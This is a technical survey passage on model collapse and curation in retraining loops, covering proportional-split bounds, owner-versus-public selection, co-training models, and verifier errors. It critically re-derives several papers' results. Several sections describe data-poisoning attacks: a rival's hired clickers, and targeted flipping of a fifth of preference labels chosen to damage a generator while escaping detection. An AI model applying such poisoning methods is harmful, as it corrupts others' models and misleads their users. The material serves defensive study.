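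κ₁ and κ₂ are upper limits on the weight each group gives to an output in the rival basin, relative to an output in its own. If genuine users give A four times the weight of B and ε = 0, then κ₁ = 1/4. If opponents always pick B, then κ₂ = 0.

Write a for the first basin's share of the outputs. Once the outside share has vanished, at least a/(a + κ₁(1−a)) of the first group's picks come from its own basin. The group makes a fraction q of all picks, so the next share is at least q times that amount. If the share has settled at a value a_∞ above zero, then a_∞ + κ₁(1−a_∞) can't be less than q. Solving this for a_∞ gives the lower bound below, and the same reasoning for the other group gives the upper bound:

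$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a_\infty \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

(If the lower bound is negative, zero replaces it, and if the upper bound exceeds one, one does.)

Falahati and colleagues also prove that neither basin disappears if q is between κ₁ and 1−κ₂, even if the split between them never settles. As leakage vanishes, both bounds approach q, so in the limit each group's share of the outputs equals its share of the selections. With more than two groups, each group's share of the outputs similarly approaches its share of the selections.

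The two-output example shows how tight the bounds are. With 70% genuine users and opponents at b = 4, both leakage factors are 1/4, and the bounds put A's final share between 60% and 93%. For two outputs, solving the large-K update gives the exact value,

$$a_\infty = \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2} - \frac{(1-q)\,\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}$$

whenever this lies between zero and one. Here it gives the same 83% as before. If the opponents always pick B, κ₂ is zero and the formula reduces to the lower bound of 60%. If the users always picked A instead, it would reduce to the upper bound of 93%. Nobody can improve either bound without adding assumptions. The survival condition is more cautious. It guarantees that both outputs last when q is between 0.25 and 0.75, while in this example they last for any q between 0.2 and 0.8.

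Under the formula, a group also gets a larger share of the outputs when its preferences are stronger. Opponents who make 30% of the selections get 17% of the outputs at b = 4, and 40% if they never pick A. The split matches the groups' sizes at every q only if neither group leaks. With leakage, it matches them only where the two groups' leakage balances, and a minority whose preferences are no stronger than the majority's gets less than its share.

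In a simulation with two preferred points, Falahati and colleagues found that the split came close to q even at moderate separation. The mean squared gap between the split and q was about 0.017 when the points were one unit apart and about 0.00005 at two units. They also report in the text that outputs outside the basins disappear about ten times faster at a distance of eight than at two, but the rates in the accompanying table are nearly the same at every distance.

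The bigger reservation is about applying large-K results to finite K. Falahati and colleagues prove that the selection factor for finite K approaches its large-K value at a rate of √(log K / K), and in a toy simulation the results barely changed once K reached 256. But the simulation didn't test K below 16, and the constants in the proof depend on how widely the rewards range. With two fully uncompromising groups, the rewards have an unlimited range, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

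The difference is large for such groups when people see only a few options. Suppose 70% of selectors always pick A when it is offered and 30% always pick B. The large-K theory gives B 30% of the outputs, but the exact calculation gives it about 12% with four options and none with two. With four options, a group that makes less than a quarter of the selections loses its favourite. If the loop shows people pairs, the smaller group's favourite disappears in this example, even with no leakage and a group as large as 49%. In the paper's retraining runs on small CIFAR-10 images, a 70/30 split also left almost no variety of classes, though small K may not be the reason. The title's claim that curated data "doesn't have to collapse" is true, but having two preferences isn't enough to prevent collapse.

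### What the loop bargains over

Falahati and colleagues interpret the proportional split as a bargain. In Nash bargaining theory, each party has a disagreement point, what it gets if talks fail. The weighted Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over those points, with each gain raised to a power that reflects the party's influence.

In their version, P₁ is a distribution over the first group's favourites and P₂ one over the second's. The parties choose a mixture with a fraction α of P₁. Each party's disagreement point is the expected reward it would get if the other side's favourites made up all the output. The first party's gain is then proportional to α and the second's to 1−α, so the weighted product is a constant times

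$$\alpha^{q}(1-\alpha)^{1-q}$$

This reaches its maximum at α = q. When leakage vanishes and rewards are constant within each basin, the loop ends at the same mixture, so Falahati and colleagues call the outcome a fair compromise.

The theorem is correct, but it establishes less about fairness than its name suggests. The exponents in the product are the selection shares, and the sizes of the rewards drop out of it, so a group gets no more by caring more. The parties can choose only among mixtures of the two favourites, so the theorem doesn't cover outputs that both groups would find acceptable.

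The large-K update has a more general bargaining property, which doesn't need separate basins. Every round raises, or at least never lowers, the product

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]\big)^{q}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]\big)^{1-q}$$

This too is an original calculation. Let m(x) be the factor by which a round multiplies the probability of output x. Each round multiplies a group's average weight by the average of m over that group's picks. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the log of the product rises by at least the average of log m over everyone's picks. Those picks follow the new model's distribution, and m is the ratio p_{t+1}/p_t, so this average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one. The divergence is never negative, so the product never falls. In the two-output example with φ = 0.3, maximising (1+3p)^0.7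 (4−3p)^0.3 again gives 83%.

Under this product, a compromise output can displace the groups' favourites. For example, two groups with negligible leakage might have favourites that already share the output in proportion to q, alongside a rare third output C. If the first group gives C a fraction c₁ of the weight it gives its favourite, and the second a fraction c₂, one round multiplies C's share by c₁ + c₂. The group sizes cancel out because a smaller group's favourite is rarer, so its members pick C more often. C's share therefore grows whenever c₁ + c₂ is above one. If the groups are equal in size and each weights C at 60% of its favourite, C's share grows by 20% in the first round, and C eventually drives out both favourites.

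The assumption that outputs outside the basins always lose share excludes this case. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that an output that violates the assumption is a compromise basin and should be included in the analysis. In simulation, they moved the two preferred points closer together, and at a distance of about two the model stopped maintaining both and merged them into a compromise. Whether that is collapse or agreement depends on whether people prefer everyone's second choice or a mixture of first choices.

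### Minority or attacker

In the product above, opponents count as a party to the bargain even if they are paid saboteurs. Because B survives, Wei and Zhang would call the 83% outcome a failure of strong robustness, while Falahati and colleagues would call it preserved diversity. The equations can't be used to determine which description is right, because two groups with the same size and weights make each selection with the same probability, whatever their motives. No amount of data on those selections would distinguish the groups.

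No choice of K is therefore neutral. If three in ten selectors weight B at 4 to 1, showing people two or four options eventually removes B. That is a good defence if those selectors are a rival's hired clickers, but if they are, say, readers who prefer another dialect, it removes the text they want. Falahati and colleagues allow q to be either the actual size of a group or a policy choice about how much influence it should have. A developer who sets q by policy has to decide first whose preferences are legitimate.

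Extreme consistency is not a reliable sign of paid opponents. They can pick B every time while ordinary people waver, but they can also imitate wavering, and some honest minorities have very strong preferences. Imitating wavering does require a larger share of the selections. With four options, opponents who lower their weighting to 4 to 1 need 35% of the selections to keep B from disappearing, instead of just under 19%. Wei and Zhang warn that filtering out unusual selections can also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. To distinguish attackers from honest minorities, a developer needs information beyond the selections, such as who controls the accounts and whether those people go on to use what they chose.

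## Theory: several curators and several models

A model can drift from its users' preferences even when every curator is careful and honest. This can happen when users share the curation with someone who has different preferences, or when the model learns from a second model that other people curate.

### An owner and a public who take turns

A company usually filters its model's outputs before the public sees them, and the public then decides which of the remaining ones to share. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a retraining loop. In each round, the owner picks from the model's outputs by the Bradley-Terry rule with a reward r_O, and the next model trains on those picks. The public then picks from the new model's outputs with its own reward r_P, and these picks join the data for the following round. Each example has to pass both the owner's and the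 public's selection, whereas in Wei and Zhang's loop it passes only one selector, which is either honest or corrupted.

The outcome depends on each side's favourites, the outputs it rewards most. If both sides have the same favourites, the loop converges on them exponentially fast, much as Ferbach and colleagues found for a single reward. If the favourites only overlap, just the shared ones survive. Falahati and colleagues call this a "lowest common denominator" effect, which seems harsh, because the public loses variety but still likes every surviving output as much as anything the model could make.

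The owner's and the public's favourites can partly overlap only if at least one side has several tied favourites. If each side has just one, disjoint favourites are the case to expect whenever their interests diverge. Falahati and colleagues' theorem shows that, in this case, only the owner's favourites survive, and among them only those the public likes best. They attribute the owner's control to moving first.

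A short calculation casts doubt on that. With many options to pick from, the owner's selection multiplies each output's probability by e^{r_O} and the public's multiplies it by e^{r_P}, apart from rescaling. If both selections carry forward in full, then after t rounds

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,(r_O(x)+r_P(x))}$$

The loop therefore converges on the outputs with the highest sum of rewards. Shared favourites always have the highest sum, so the calculation agrees with the first two results. It disagrees with the third:

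| Favourites | Survivors by the theorems | Survivors by the calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | All of them | All of them |
| Overlapping | Only the shared ones | Only the shared ones |
| Disjoint | Those of the owner's favourites that the public likes best | Outputs with the highest r_O + r_P |

Suppose the model makes three outputs, X, Y and C. The owner weights them 4, 1 and 3, and the public weights them 1, 4 and 3. Each full round multiplies their probabilities by 4, 4 and 9 before rescaling, so C takes over, although by the theorem X should win. C is the second choice of both the owner and the public.

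The owner's advantage returns if most of the training data have passed only the owner's selection. In this example, X holds its place against C as long as less than a sixth of the training examples have also passed the public's selection. The owner's advantage then comes from filtering more of the data, not from filtering first.

Going first can still make the owner look stronger. Without C, and with equal amounts of X and Y at the start, the owner's picks raise X to 80% each round and the public's picks bring it back to 50%. The released models train on the owner's picks, so anyone who looked only at those models would think the owner was winning.

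Falahati and colleagues report that their simulations confirm the theorem, but they are weak tests of it. In one, the outputs are points on a plane, and the owner and the public each prefer a circle of radius 1. In each of 100 rounds, the owner picks 100 points, a simple model trained on them generates 200 more, and the public keeps 50. In the disjoint case, the circles' centres are three units apart, and the points end up on the part of the owner's circle nearest the public's. By the reward formulas, that spot has exactly the same sum of rewards as its mirror image in the public's circle, so the points may have ended up in the owner's circle by chance or because of when they were measured.

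In the other simulation, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, writes short texts, and the two sides disagree about length. The disjoint run settled at around four words. The owner's preferred range is one to three words in the description of the set-up, but three to four in the results. The theorem predicts four words if the range is three to four. If it is one to three, the loop settled on a compromise that neither side ranks first, which the theorem rules out.

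Another of their theorems, directly relevant to hostile selectors, states that neither side can gain by selecting against its true tastes. This follows if the owner's favourites always survive, but not if the sum of rewards decides. When the owner in the three-output example picks as though X had a weight of 10, each round multiplies X by 10 and C by 9, so X takes over. The owner therefore gains by exaggerating, as did the opponents who always picked B.

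### The impossibility theorem

Falahati and colleagues' main result is a proof that, if the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can combine three properties that a fair loop might have: each side keeps some of the favourites that the other side doesn't share, swapping the two reward functions leaves the outcome unchanged, and the outcome doesn't depend on how often the first model produced each output. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry selection, a model that fits its data exactly, fixed and continuous rewards, and original data whose share of the dataset shrinks to zero.

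They conclude that designers must choose which property to give up. But their own results on overlapping and disjoint favourites show that the first property always fails, so giving up either of the others would not improve coverage in this loop.

They also extend the conclusion to every recursive Bradley-Terry mechanism, which is too broad. In the two-preference loop that Falahati and colleagues analysed separately, a random draw decides whose reward governs each selection. Suppose there are two outputs and two equal groups, which prefer opposite outputs by 4 to 1. The large-K version of that loop then settles at an even split from any start that includes both outputs, and so has all three properties. Coverage fails in the owner-and-public loop because every example must satisfy both sides.

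### Two models that train on each other's outputs

Developers also fine-tune language models on text generated by other models, as in Stanford's Alpaca project. The second model inherits the preferences of the first model's curators. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that can train on each other's output. In each round, each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected synthetic data and human-curated synthetic data. The synthetic data can come from either model, and each model has its own users with their own reward.

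A stable point is a pair of models that retraining reproduces exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that if real data exceed some threshold share of both training sets in every round, there is exactly one stable point and the models converge to it from any starting pair. The threshold depends on the models, losses and rewards, so no single percentage guarantees convergence for every system.

Real data help because they don't react to the models, so a small change in both models alters only the synthetic part of the next training set. With enough real data, these changes shrink toward zero over successive rounds. Wei and colleagues use the same kind of argument to show that users' shifting tastes and the model settle at one joint equilibrium. Having enough real data is only a sufficient condition for convergence, and Zhao and colleagues prove convergence for a single model with several kinds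 of curators in settings where such arguments fail.

Real data also limit how much curation can change the result. Zhang and colleagues show that above the threshold, the difference between each model's final reward and the reward from training on real data alone is at most proportional to the synthetic share. This bound covers gains from good curation as well as losses from conflicting curation, so using real data to defend against hostile selectors also limits the benefit of good curation.

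### How more curation can lower a model's own reward

Zhang and colleagues then increase the curated share of one model's data slightly and work out where the stable point moves. They call the effect on that model's own reward self-influence and the effect on the other model's reward cross-influence. If h is the curated share and J is the model's long-run reward on a fixed set of test inputs, self-influence is

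$$\frac{dJ}{dh} = \frac{1}{1-h}\,\langle g,\; S a\rangle$$

Here a is the direction in which the curated examples push the model's parameters, and g is the direction that would raise the model's reward fastest. The matrix S gives the total effect of the push after it has passed back and forth between the models and both have settled. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. For cross-influence, g is the other model's direction, and another matrix converts the push into a change in that model's parameters.

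Self-influence can turn negative in two ways. The simpler one is that adding curated data moves the model away from what its own users want. This can happen when many of its curated examples come from a partner whose users want something else, because the model then partly learns those users' preferences.

In the less obvious case, the push is helpful, but its indirect effects through the other model reverse it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes captions and a model that makes images. Their numbers are flawed, however, because each trip from captions to images and back multiplies one component of the change by about −1.64, so the loop diverges and never reaches the stable point where the formula applies.

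The effect still appears with less extreme invented numbers. Suppose users want vivid captions, and the captions that curators pick happen to be shorter as well as more vivid. Each round, the curated data add 1 to vividness and subtract 1 from length. The image model learns from the captions, and shorter captions lead it to make plainer pictures. For every unit of length lost, the plainer pictures reduce the vividness of the next captions by 0.8 and their length by 0.5.

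In the first round, the captions gain 1 in vividness and lose 1 in length, so a developer who tested only this round would see a clear success. In the second, the curated data again add 1 to vividness, but the plainer pictures subtract 0.8, leaving a gain of 0.2. Length is now down by 1.5. In the third, the pictures subtract 1.2 from vividness, which leaves the captions 0.2 less vivid than if nobody had curated them. Vividness falls to −0.4 in the fourth round and settles at −0.6, even though the curators picked vivid captions every time.

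This loop converges, but its echoes are too strong to meet the conditions that Zhang and colleagues assume for their formula. In linear examples like the caption one, their convergence condition keeps the first full echo below a sixteenth of the original push, and all the echoes together below a fifteenth. Echoes that weak can reverse a push only if it was already more than 86 degrees from the direction users want, and so nearly useless. So when the theory guarantees convergence in such systems, echoes alone rarely make curation backfire. They become a serious risk when the models depend on each other more heavily.

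Zhang and colleagues also ran a 24-dimensional version of the caption-and-image system that does converge, with a curated share of 40%. With weak coupling between the models, more curation of the first model raised both models' rewards. With strong coupling, it still raised the first model's reward but lowered the second's, even though the push that reached the second model was in a helpful direction. This confirms that echoes can reverse cross-influence, but not that they can reverse self-influence.

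### Warm pictures, cool pictures and short summaries

The proofs require strongly convex losses, meaning that the training error has a single lowest point and curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Neural network losses don't satisfy this. The influence formulas also give only the slope at the stable point, which may not predict the effect of a large change. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the theory on real networks.

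The image experiment used two diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, trained on 25,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures. Curation rewarded warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. In each round, both models trained on 8,000 pictures, half real and half curated. The warm model then received 2,000 extra curated pictures per round, and the experiment compared six arrangements for how much curated data each model took from the other.

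Extra curation raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its curated pictures came from the cool model, but lowered it in an arrangement where that share was larger. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to conflicting examples, so it illustrates a push in the wrong direction that doesn't depend on echoes. When the two models took 70% and 80% of their curated data from each other, both produced pictures with roughly natural tones and earned low rewards, and extra curation changed little.

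Cross-influence was easier to see. In one arrangement, the warm model used only its own curated pictures, while the cool model took all of its curated pictures from the warm one. The cool model's output gradually turned warm, and sooner when the warm model received extra curation. Careless choices by the cool model's users could not have caused any of this.

These runs support convergence for non-convex losses too, since both models' rewards had levelled off by round 54. The levelling-off is better evidence than the very small parameter changes Zhang and colleagues also report, because their formula divides by the squared size of the parameter vector, which makes changes in a large network look small.

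The extra pictures also raised the curated share from 50% to 60% and cut the real share from 50% to 40%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more curation from that of less real data. The reward was extreme, because a picture of a single colour scores best, and many outputs became blurs with the original subject unrecognisable. Zhang and colleagues describe the set-up as a stress test and an existence proof. It shows that more curation doesn't always help, but it doesn't measure how often more curation would hurt a commercial image generator.

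The language experiment shows how such a conflict could go unnoticed. Two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, learned different tasks: one summarised long news articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on data from the other, with no real data. Each model's reward hardly changed on its own task but rose on the other's kind of input, which Zhang and colleagues call preference domain mismatch. A developer who checked only the summariser's summaries would have concluded that the other model had no influence on it. The experiment didn't vary the amount of curation, so it provides no evidence that curation backfires in language models.

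## Experiments that retrain image models on corrupted selections

The theory assumes that each new model copies its selected training data exactly, which no neural network does. Several teams have therefore retrained real image generators on selected outputs to test whether the predictions still hold. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. The users are simulated, and no people take part. A program called a classifier labels what each generated image shows, and a formula turns the label into a reward for the simulated users.

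### Honest selection

Ferbach and colleagues first trained a flow model, a generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture, on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures, simulated users kept 2,500 of them by Bradley-Terry choice, and the model trained on those alone. The reward was five times the probability that the classifier gave to "aeroplane". A simulated user shown one obvious aeroplane and one obvious frog would therefore pick the aeroplane 99.3% of the time.

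Over ten rounds, the average reward kept rising and the model collapsed onto aeroplanes, as the theorem predicts. Three independent runs gave similar curves. Because a classifier defined the reward, the reward could also have risen if the model generated images that only the classifier would recognise as aeroplanes.

In another experiment, Ferbach and colleagues used the classifier's confidence as the reward, regardless of which class it predicted. This reward doesn't explicitly favor any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The average reward rose again, and the proportions of the ten classes became increasingly unequal. An automatic quality scorer could introduce the same kind of systematic error into a deployed retraining loop.

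### A rival that hires clickers

Wei and Zhang designed their experiments around the hypothetical company that hires people to sabotage a competitor's model. The company wants the bad selections to damage the model but look ordinary enough to escape notice. These aims conflict because the most damaging selections tend to differ most from what honest users would pick.

The attacker shows the competitor's current pictures to its own users to learn which ones people prefer. The attacker has to repeat this as retraining changes the competitor's model.

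Two assumptions make the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. The two companies' users have the same tastes, so the attacker's own records describe the competitor's users accurately. The attacker also knows how many of its bad selections will reach the training set. Wei and Zhang acknowledge that a real attacker might not know this. They also don't estimate what the attack would cost.

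### Flipping a fifth of the labels

Wei and Zhang used a diffusion model that generated 50,000 pictures per round and trained on a selected 25,000. The simulated users' reward for each picture was 10 minus its class number, so they liked aeroplanes (class 0) most, with a reward of 10, and trucks (class 9) least, with a reward of 1.

A reward model made the selections. It learned from pairs of pictures, each labeled with the one users preferred. To simulate corruption, Wei and Zhang flipped 20% of these labels before training the reward model. They compared flipping labels at random with flipping labels chosen to do as much damage as possible.

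With no flipped labels, the generator made more and more aeroplanes and the average reward rose steadily. With targeted flips, the reward fell throughout, and the generator ended up making mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes users liked least. (The paper's text calls class 9 "frog", but its own class list has trucks there.)

The pictures stayed recognisable, and Wei and Zhang report no significant loss of image quality, so a developer who checked only whether the pictures looked good would have missed the attack. Mixing in real images moved the model back towards the real data but not towards what users preferred.

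Wei and Zhang repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a reward of 100 minus the class number. The average reward again rose under honest selection, and under targeted flips it fell as pictures from classes 60 to 99 became more common. The classifier behind this reward correctly labels only about 73% of real test images, so the reward is a rougher measure than on CIFAR-10. Such errors would add noise to both curves but would not easily make one rise and the other fall. Wei and Zhang don't report random flips on CIFAR-100, so their comparison of random and targeted flips covers only CIFAR-10.

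### Random flips went both ways

Wei and Zhang show three CIFAR-10 runs with 20% of the labels flipped at random. The reward rose slightly and then fluctuated in one run, was still rising in the later rounds of another, and fell gradually throughout the third.

The falling run is hard to reconcile with the theory. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random has the same effect as replacing two-fifths of them with coin tosses, because a coin toss matches the original label half the time. If users choosing between pairs of pictures made errors at this rate, each round would keep 60% of its gain, and the loop would still converge on aeroplanes, but more slowly.

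The theory leaves out the reward model, which learns from the labels and then scores the pictures for selection. When thousands of people click independently, their random errors largely cancel. But a reward model trained on a limited number of labels can overrate trucks by chance, and it then applies that error to all 50,000 pictures.

Wei and Zhang attribute the varied results to the randomness of the flips. Randomness explains a fluctuating reward better than one that falls round after round. A steady fall probably requires mistakes to carry over between rounds. The retraining loop could carry them over, because the labelled pairs come from the current model. Once aeroplanes become rare, few labelled pairs include them, so the reward model has little evidence from which to relearn that users like them. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

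It is also unclear how noisy the labels were before the flips. In the main text, Wei and Zhang draw the labels from a Bradley-Terry model, so a user prefers an aeroplane to an automobile only 73% of the time. In their published algorithm, the picture with the higher reward is always labelled as preferred. After random flips, the aeroplane would win only 64% of the comparisons in the Bradley-Terry version, which would leave the reward model with a much weaker signal than in the algorithm's version.

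Three runs show that random flips can lead to either outcome, but they are too few to show how often each occurs. There are also no repeated runs without flips for comparison. Ferbach and colleagues' repeated runs varied little, but they used a fixed reward instead of one learned from labels. So the claim that noise only slows a loop down is much safer when people select the pictures directly than when a reward model selects them.

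### The damage after one round

Wei and Zhang also compared five ways of choosing which 20% of the labels to flip and measured the average reward after one round.

| How the attacker chose the labels | Average reward after one round |
| --- | --- |
| No flipped labels | 6.36 |
| Optimisation, with a different reward model from the target's | 5.65 |
| Optimisation, with the same reward model as the target's | 5.60 |
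| First simple rule | 5.60 |
| Second simple rule | 5.56 |
| Search that balanced damage against detectability | 5.47 |

A generator that made all ten classes equally often would score 5.5. If the original model was roughly balanced, one round of honest selection raised the score by about 0.86, and the attacks cancelled nearly all of that gain. They did not clearly push the score below its starting point, so the decline in the longer runs took more than one round to develop.

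The attack worked almost as well when the attacker used a different reward model from the target's. This is a weak test of how much an attacker must know, because both reward models took their image features from the same pretrained classifier. Reward models from two real companies would probably have less in common.

In Wei and Zhang's results, the second simple rule lowered the average reward more than either version of optimisation did. The first lowered it more than one version and 0.002 less than the other. These results don't support their statement that the simple rules were weaker than optimisation and left higher average rewards. In their appendix, they instead describe the simple rules as leaving a lower average reward but an unexpectedly large share of automobiles.

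None of these averages has an error bar. If each covers 50,000 pictures, sampling error alone is about 0.01, and differences between repeated runs are probably larger. The averages for the five attacks differ by at most 0.17, and even the weakest attack is 0.71 below honest selection. All five therefore probably did real damage, but their ranking could change in a repeat of the experiment. The search was the strongest attack, but it also took much more computing time.

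Honest selection also raised the average less than the theory predicts. Bradley-Terry users who saw only two pictures at a time should raise it to about 7.0 in one round from a balanced start, and more options should raise it further. The shortfall could come from the learned reward model, imperfect copying by the generator or an unbalanced start.

### A corrupted reward model instead of a corrupted crowd

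The experiments fit the theory less closely than they seem to. The theory assumes that a share φ of the selections is hostile and the rest are honest. In the published algorithm, a single reward model trained on a mixture of original and flipped labels makes all the selections, so no honest selections offset its mistakes. This corresponds to φ = 1 in the formula, with the corrupted reward r̃ equal to the reward the model has learned.

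When φ is 1, the honest term in the exact large-K formula disappears, and the expected value of e^r falls whenever the covariance between genuine and corrupted weights is negative. The targeted runs are consistent with this, although Wei and Zhang don't report the covariance they achieved. The runs confirm that selecting training data by a bad enough reward makes a model worse. They don't test whether an honest majority can outweigh a hostile minority, which is the harder question the theory addresses.

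If a hostile fifth of a crowd always picked the worse of two pictures and everyone else followed the genuine reward, one round from a balanced start would still keep about 58% of the gain from honest selection. The figure is almost the same with unlimited options. The attacks in the experiment did much more damage, leaving at most 17% of the gain.

The experimental attacker did so much better because it could choose which labels to flip from the whole dataset. When the ten classes are equally common, only 18% of random pairs contain exactly one aeroplane. An attacker who can flip any 20% of the labels could reverse all of those comparisons, leaving no record that anyone had preferred an aeroplane. Hired clickers can't do this because they can't change other people's choices. If they made a fifth of the selections, honest users would still judge about four-fifths of the pairs that include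 aeroplanes.

The experiment therefore resembles an attack on stored preference data more than the clicking campaign that motivated it. It is still relevant to real systems, because a reward model also made the selections for LAION-Aesthetics. When a reward model makes the selections, a few bad ratings can affect all of them.

A smaller mismatch is that the theory tracks the average of e^r, while Wei and Zhang plot the average of r, and the two can move in opposite directions. A generator that makes 20% aeroplanes and 80% trucks has an average r of only 2.8, about half that of a balanced generator. Its average e^r is 26% higher, because aeroplanes have r = 10 and e^10 is large enough to dominate the sum. This difference hardly matters for the targeted runs, where the generator moved towards the least popular classes, but it could change the interpretation of the random runs. In the random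 run that fluctuated, the generator still made a reasonable number of aeroplanes and automobiles, so its average e^r may have risen.

### A minority preference that disappears

Falahati and colleagues came closer to testing a crowd with conflicting preferences. They reused the flow model of Ferbach and colleagues and ran it for 25 rounds, generating 50,000 pictures and selecting 2,500 in each round. Each selection followed one of two rewards, picked at random, which favoured different CIFAR-10 classes. They varied how often the minority's reward applied.

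They measured variety by the entropy of the classes, which is 0 if every picture belongs to one class, 0.69 if the pictures are split evenly between two classes and 2.30 if they are split evenly among all ten. For two groups with strong preferences, the large-K theory predicts that the two favourites will appear in proportion to their shares of the selections. The last column below gives the entropy that would result.

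| Minority's share of selections | Measured entropy | Entropy of a proportional split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

A minority that made up to 30% of the selections had almost no effect on the pictures. If only the two favourite classes remained, an entropy of 0.04 means that fewer than 1% of the pictures showed the minority's class. The small differences among the first four rows are probably noise, since the pictures varied less with a 10% minority than with none. The jump in entropy between minority shares of 30% and 40% is far too large to dismiss as noise, though these results also lack error bars.

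In the last row, the balanced run reached an entropy of 1.10, which is what three equally common classes would give, even though two classes can't produce an entropy above 0.69. Either some pictures from other classes remained after 25 rounds of selection, or the classifier assigned some ambiguous pictures to other classes.

Small sets of options could explain why the minority's class vanished. When both groups are uncompromising, the smaller one loses its favourite class if its share of the selections is below 1/K, where K is the number of options. With three options, the threshold is one-third, which lies between 0.3 and 0.4, where the measured jump occurs. The speed also fits. If the classes start evenly split and there are three options, a 30% minority's class would fall to about 0.7% of the pictures after 25 rounds, giving an entropy of 0.04. With two options, a 40% minority's class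 would also have almost vanished by then, but it didn't.

Falahati and colleagues don't state K, the number of options per selection, for these runs, but keeping 2,500 pictures out of 50,000 suggests it was about 20. At that K, the theory predicts that a 30% minority should keep close to 30% of the pictures. If K was that large, something outside the theory removed the minority's class, perhaps the way the network learns from a training set with one dominant class.

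Falahati and colleagues' toy simulation of different values of K can't settle this, because it tracked average reward and diversity, not a minority's share. Even at the smallest K they tested, 16, the threshold for a fully loyal minority is about 6%, so the simulation didn't cover values of K at which a 30% minority would lose. They describe the CIFAR-10 result as partial collapse towards the dominant preference, but don't discuss why it differs so much from the proportional split in their theory.

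If the minority consists of saboteurs, the result is reassuring, because what they favoured died out even though they made nearly a third of the selections. It also seems to contradict Wei and Zhang's runs, in which flipping only a fifth of the labels let the least popular classes take over. The most likely reason is that the corruption entered at different points. In Falahati and colleagues' runs, each minority selection added one picture to the training set, where the majority's selections could outnumber it, whereas Wei and Zhang's flipped labels changed the reward model that chose every picture. To judge how much harm a given share of corruption could do, a developer therefore needs to know whether it applies to the selections themselves or to the data used to train an automatic selector.

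### More preferences, learned tastes and a larger model

When Falahati and colleagues gave equal weight to more classes, more variety survived. Entropy rose from 1.10 with two preferences to 1.36 with three and 1.67 with four, then barely moved with five. Their main quality score, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far generated images differ as a group from real ones, so lower is better. It improved from 77.6 with two preferences to 35.9 with five. Both missing classes and bad pictures worsen the score, so the improvement may reflect variety more than picture quality.

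Another experiment replaced the artificial class preferences with three existing reward models, PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which are closer to the selectors developers might use in practice. After 25 rounds with a single reward model, the distance worsened to between 60 and 72. With two in equal proportion it was 52 to 58, and with all three it was about 44.

When PickScore and ImageReward shared the selections, the pictures' aesthetic scores, which played no part in the selection, became almost as uniform as under a single reward. Combining several selectors therefore preserves variety mainly in the qualities that those selectors reward. None of these runs included careless or hostile choices, so they don't show whether a mixture of reward models would limit the damage from a corrupted one.

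The same paper includes a retraining loop with a larger model, the language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In each of 30 rounds, the model generated 500 responses and was trained on those selected by two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Selecting for helpfulness alone made the responses less safe, and selecting for safety alone made them less helpful. An equal mixture of the two kept both helpfulness and safety competitive and preserved more varied wording.

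The model's predictions of unseen text still got worse under the equal mixture, though less than with either reward alone. The run suggests that repeated selection affects language models much as it does small image generators, but Qwen-2.5-1.5B is far smaller than the models behind leading commercial products. Both reward models also worked as intended, so the run doesn't show how a language model would change if some of the judgements behind them were wrong.

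## Experiments with honest but unreliable verifiers

A verifier is any person, program or model that accepts or rejects synthetic examples. Many of the wrong judgements verifiers make in a retraining loop are accidental. A program that marks maths answers may reject "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2", and a set of tests may pass a faulty program because none of them triggers the fault. Most of the experiments below concern answers that are either right or wrong, so they measure correctness rather than users' tastes.

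### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a bad example and a false rejection when it discards a good one. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones. The next training set then has 540 correct answers and 120 incorrect ones, so 82% of it is correct, compared with 60% before filtering.

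The improvement depends on the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers. Here the ratio is three, so filtering triples the odds of a correct answer from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1. A verifier that accepted only 3% of correct answers and 1% of incorrect ones would produce the same odds, but it would keep 22 answers instead of 660. Bakshi and Chakraborty use the same arithmetic for a filter meant to keep human-made data and remove synthetic data. If the filter keeps each item with a 50% chance, whatever its source, the mix stays the same and the sample shrinks by half.

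### Errors that repeat

If the next model copies the accepted answers exactly, the large-K update applies again, with the verifier's acceptance rate for each kind of answer in place of e^r. Over many rounds, the kinds of answer with the highest acceptance rate come to dominate the model's output, so error rates measured on the first batch don't determine the final mix of answers.

Three hypothetical verifiers each accept 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones in the first batch. The first makes its errors at random. The second never detects one particular flaw, which 120 of the 400 incorrect answers share, but it detects every other flaw and rejects a random tenth of the correct answers. The third misses the same flaw and always rejects the same tenth of the correct answers, perhaps because they use unusual notation.

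| Share of correct answers after | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 81.8% | 93.1% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
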